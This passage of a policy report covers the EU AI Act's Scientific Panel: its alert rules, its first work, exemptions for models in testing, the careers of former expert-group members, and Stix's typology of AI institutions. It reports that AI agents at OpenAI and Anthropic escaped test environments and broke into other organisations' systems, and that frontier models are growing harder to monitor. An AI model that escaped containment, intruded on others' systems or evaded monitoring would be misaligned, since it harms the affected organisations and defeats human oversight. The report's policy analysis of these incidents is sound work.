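If a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first sign a declaration on how they will use the material and describe how they will keep it confidential. Even then, the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. If the documents led to a proposal for an alert, up to 57 members would therefore have to vote on it without having seen the evidence.

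It is also unclear whether members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can use this procedure. Only a rapporteur can make the request, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair.

### What the panel has done so far

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after opening applications. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's qualified alerts to monitor models during the year in between. The panel could not issue any alerts for the first ten months of that year because its members had not been appointed.

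Most of the members work in academia, and the others work in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. The panel recommends candidates for both posts by a simple majority, but the Commission appoints them.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed such losses of control, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen considered the EU's existing rules adequate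 for dealing with rogue agents.

By then the AI Office had begun to use its new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

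After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this on 9 October, but it is unclear whether the question came from its members.

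These questions are the panel's most concrete contribution so far. However, the AI Office sent them in its own requests, and there is no sign that the panel has used the formal procedure that needs 20 members. The panel has not yet had to rely on its legal rights to have influence, because the AI Office wanted the experts' help.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on the subjects where it needed scientific advice, and members could propose topics of their own. They then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas:

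- evaluations of models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was thus still deciding what its first pieces of work should be.

### No known alert and no formal investigation yet

There is no public record of a qualified alert as of early December 2026. The Commission has described the panel's advice and questions, but no alert. An alert could remain confidential, because the transparency rules require opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for business secrets, but do not mention alerts. But the panel had little reason to issue one over the summer's incidents, because the companies had disclosed them and the AI Office was already asking questions.

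The Commission has not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic either. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly before the end of the month, though the decision could slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

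### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

An investigation could fail because the Act may not cover the incidents. Both happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemptions apply to testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

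Article 2 contains two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This seems unlikely to apply to a model that a company plans to sell. Article 2(8) is more useful to companies because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

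A company could argue that a closed test environment is the opposite of real-world conditions. The Commission could reply that the test stopped being closed when the agent reached another organisation's systems. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the exemption for the test itself would matter less. Timing may also matter a lot, because a company that already had the model on the market when the test went wrong would find it much harder to invoke an exemption for work before release.

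The answer also matters for the panel, because loss of control is one of its five areas of work and developers often first see such behaviour in their own tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have nothing to enforce after an alert about an unreleased model, and the panel would have to wait until the model was on sale.

### Dependence on the AI Office

Like the Board and the Forum, the panel cannot sanction anyone. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales. The panel also depends on the Commission for much of its organisation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality.

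Payment may also influence what the experts work on. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid for tasks the AI Office requests. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can claim travel expenses but no fee, even though an alert on a complicated model could take weeks. This gives busy academics a reason to put the AI Office's priorities before their own.

The AI Office has few people to follow up on the panel's findings. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. The panel has more members, but they have other jobs. The AI Office must decide what to do about an alert within two weeks, and a small team with a full workload could simply close it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and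 resourcing of enforcement.

In November, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) sent EU leaders an open letter. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about their own models, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Panel members could do some of this checking if the Commission appoints them as evaluators under Article 92.

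## Where the group's former members went in EU AI policy

At least three of the High-Level Expert Group's original 52 members (6%) sit on bodies that the AI Act created. Two, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, are among the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, and at least one, Catelijne Muller, is on the Advisory Forum. Charlotte Stix, the group's former coordinator, is also on the panel. Other members stayed in EU AI policy as researchers, lobbyists or campaigners.

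### Counting people and organisations

The figure for the panel comes from comparing the European Commission's July 2018 list of the expert group's 52 members, copied in *europa.eu AI* (2018), with the Commission's current list of the panel's experts. People and organisations need to be counted separately because both could be members of the expert group. The Commission's 2018 call for applications distinguished between individuals appointed in a personal capacity, individuals who represented a shared interest, and organisations. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, was a member as an organisation and sent Lorena Jaume-Palasí. Such an organisation could join a later body and send someone else.

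| Body | People who were in the expert group | Organisations with someone in both |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel (60 members) | 2 (Chatila, Heintz) | None, as only individuals can join |
| Advisory Forum (179 members) | At least 1 (Muller) | At least 1 (FRA) |

Joanna Goodey, a head of department at FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, was in the expert group. FRA has a permanent seat on the Forum, so the Commission did not select it for its experience in the group.

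The membership also changed after July 2018. Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, told the European Parliament that people from a reserve list had replaced members who left, and that the group ended with 50 experts (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022). EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56, probably because it includes some replacements. For example, it mentions Airbus, which is not on the 2018 list. The table could therefore omit someone who joined the group late and now sits on one of the new bodies.

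The panel's rules partly explain the small overlap. Industry had 23 of the expert group's final 50 places, and the panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider. The panel also focuses on general-purpose models, while the group covered everything from ethics to investment. Without knowing how many former members applied, one can't tell whether the Commission preferred new people.

Some research networks have a much larger presence on the panel. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten of the 60 experts as affiliates, including Heintz. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the experts work or used to work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The list of 52 does not include him, vice-chair Nicolas Moës or the Forum's two co-chairs.

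### Chatila, Heintz and Stix on the panel

In 2018 Chatila was a professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne University in Paris. Heintz was an associate professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden, where he still works. Both now advise on a kind of AI that was far less prominent during the group's mandate, which ended more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

The Commission judged both men qualified in 2018 and again in 2026, which is evidence of their continuing expertise. Their appointments do not show that either man shaped a particular rule in the AI Act, since the Commission appointed the panel 22 months after the Act entered into force, and the panel advises on applying the law.

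The public can learn more about the two men's interests now than when they were in the expert group, because the Commission publishes the panel members' biographies and declarations of interests. Experts who applied to the old group in a personal capacity also had to declare their interests, and Breton said the Commission had checked the declarations. But EUobserver reported that the Commission refused a request to release them because they contained personal data.

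Stix doesn't count towards the overlap, because she coordinated the group's work without being a member. She is one of two people on the panel who used to be members of the Leverhulme Centre.

### Muller on the Forum

Muller worked on AI policy before the expert group. According to ALLAI, the organisation she heads, she began as rapporteur on AI for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which gives the EU institutions the views of employers, workers and other civil-society groups. A rapporteur drafts the committee's opinion on a subject. The Commission's 2018 list gives the EESC as her affiliation.

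Other members had public roles before they joined. Stefano Quintarelli chaired the steering committee of Italy's digital agency, and Yann Bonnet had been secretary general of the French Digital Council. A former member's later appointment may therefore be due as much to their earlier career as to their membership in the group.

When the Commission appointed Muller to the Forum, she said that Europe had continuously approached AI from the perspective of many disciplines and stakeholders, and that the Forum "aims to continue this approach which I strongly support". This is a fair description of the format. Both bodies bring together companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission chose the members of both. But some members of the expert group thought that the mix had worked badly. Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that it was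 "not a democratic process at all". His confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions withdrew to make room.

Muller also criticised the Digital Omnibus. She warned that it could weaken the Act's response to new kinds of AI and said, "This is the worst time to loosen the reins". By then it was too late for her to influence the Omnibus through the Forum.

### Research and auditing

Andrea Renda was more directly involved in preparing the Act. He was a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, while in the expert group. He then led a CEPS study for the Commission on the impact of the proposed AI regulation, according to EUobserver. The study supported the Commission's impact assessment, the document in which it compares policy options and estimates their costs and benefits.

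A study of this kind can affect which options and costs officials take seriously, so Renda's role is better evidence of possible influence than appearing on two membership lists. But crediting him with a particular article would require evidence that the study changed the draft.

EUobserver also raised questions about his funding. From 2017 to 2020, Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the corporate members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 a year. Renda replied that neither position had interfered with his work in the group and that Google had no part in choosing him for the chair. EUobserver reported no case in which a company had changed his advice.

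Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared the lobbying of big technology companies with that of tobacco companies, suggested a less direct effect: academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for jobs the companies fund, so views friendly to industry become overrepresented among academics and policymakers. If he is right, the advice as a whole could lean towards industry even if each expert were independent.

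The philosopher Luciano Floridi moved into auditing, which means checking AI systems against ethical or legal requirements. In late 2020, a few months after the group closed, he said the field was moving from principles towards standards and that somebody would turn this into a business. He was in contact with "some major companies" that hoped to sell audits once rules arrived. In 2021 he co-authored the paper by Mökander and colleagues on conformity assessments, the checks that high-risk systems must pass before sale. While he was in the group, Floridi had funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. He told EUobserver that funders did not influence his research or advice.

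### Lobbying and campaigning

DIGITALEUROPE, which openly represented its industry in the group, commented on the Commission's plans for a law while it was still a member. It dates its response to the White Paper consultation to 17 June 2020, five weeks before it announced that its work in the group was over. The Commission therefore heard from the association both as an adviser and as a lobby group.

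Euronews (2025) reported in October that an NGO's research had put DIGITALEUROPE among the ten biggest spenders on digital lobbying in Brussels. The ten spent €49 million in total, compared with €40 million two years earlier, and DIGITALEUROPE's budget had grown by €1.2 million. Google was also among the ten and had sent an AI researcher, Jakob Uszkoreit, to the expert group. The other eight had nobody on the group's 2018 list, although many large technology companies belong to DIGITALEUROPE. The figures do not show how much of the money was spent on lobbying over the AI Act.

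Consumer and digital rights organisations from the group also stayed active. BEUC, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch each had someone among the group's 52 members, and all three signed the April 2026 letter, published by ECNL (2026), about the Forum's late start. They asked the Commission to set up a new body for the kind of advice they had once given in the expert group.

Ursula Pachl, BEUC's representative in the group, told EUobserver that its recommendations on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down". According to EUobserver, the Commission used only five of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that all the members had agreed on in its 2021 proposal, and described environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

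### Stix's four roles for an AI institution

Five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Stix published *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on how governments should design institutions for AI. She argued that early choices matter because institutions are hard to change once they exist. She considered an institution's purpose, its geographical reach and its capacity, meaning its staff and technical equipment. Most of the paper deals with purpose. It describes four possible roles and sketches what a European AI Agency might do in each.

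| Role | Main task | Example for a European AI Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Align the work of governments or other bodies | Help member states apply the AI Act consistently |
| Analyser | Collect and interpret information | Track AI progress across the EU |
| Developer | Turn findings into policy proposals | Propose new high-risk uses for the Act to cover |
| Investigator | Check whether others follow the rules | Inspect the bodies that assess high-risk systems |

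If the EU had too few bodies to assess high-risk systems, an analyser would report the shortage, and a developer would propose which institutions should do the missing assessments and how. An investigator would check that the existing bodies all applied equally high standards.

Stix gave the proposed AI Board as an example of a coordinator, a body meant to align separate policies and activities. She put the European Data Protection Board in the same category, although its decisions, unlike the AI Board's, can be binding. She sorted bodies by purpose, so those in the same category can differ in power. She also warned against treating coordinators as powerless, because they can decide which work gets attention, and members with more resources may dominate the common position.

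The Commission's proposal did not include an agency, but the European Parliament had called for one in 2017 and 2019. Stix thought it "not unlikely" that the EU would have one within ten years. She did not recommend a particular version and expected real institutions to combine several roles. A coordinating agency with all 27 member states as founding members might react slowly in a crisis. An agency that developed proposals would need independence from the Commission and the governments, and enough political standing for them to act on those proposals. An investigating agency would depend heavily on having a legal right to see internal documents, and the EU would also have to decide whether the agency could punish anyone.

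Five years later, the EU has no agency of the kind Stix had in mind. The Parliament's 2023 plan for an independent AI Office came close to creating one, but the final law kept the Office inside the Commission. The Office has an investigator's powers over general-purpose models, but not the independence from the Commission that Stix envisaged. The Board is still mainly a coordinator, and the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum are closest to analysers.

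Stix's argument about analysers applies particularly well to the Forum. She argued that whoever requests an analysis can narrow it, even unintentionally, by how they frame the question. Familiar concerns may then get more attention while new ones go unnoticed. The Forum prepares its opinions on request, so it has little protection against this. The panel has more, because its members can start preparing an alert themselves.

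Stix also wanted public institutions to have their own computing power, test facilities and technical staff. Without them, she argued, officials have to rely on others to tell them what the technology can do, which gives those others influence over the rules. She cited the High-Level Expert Group as an example of outside expertise, and asked how officials without technical knowledge would know what to ask such a group. The AI Office has its own evaluation unit, but it is small and still needs a good deal of help from outsiders, including Stix.
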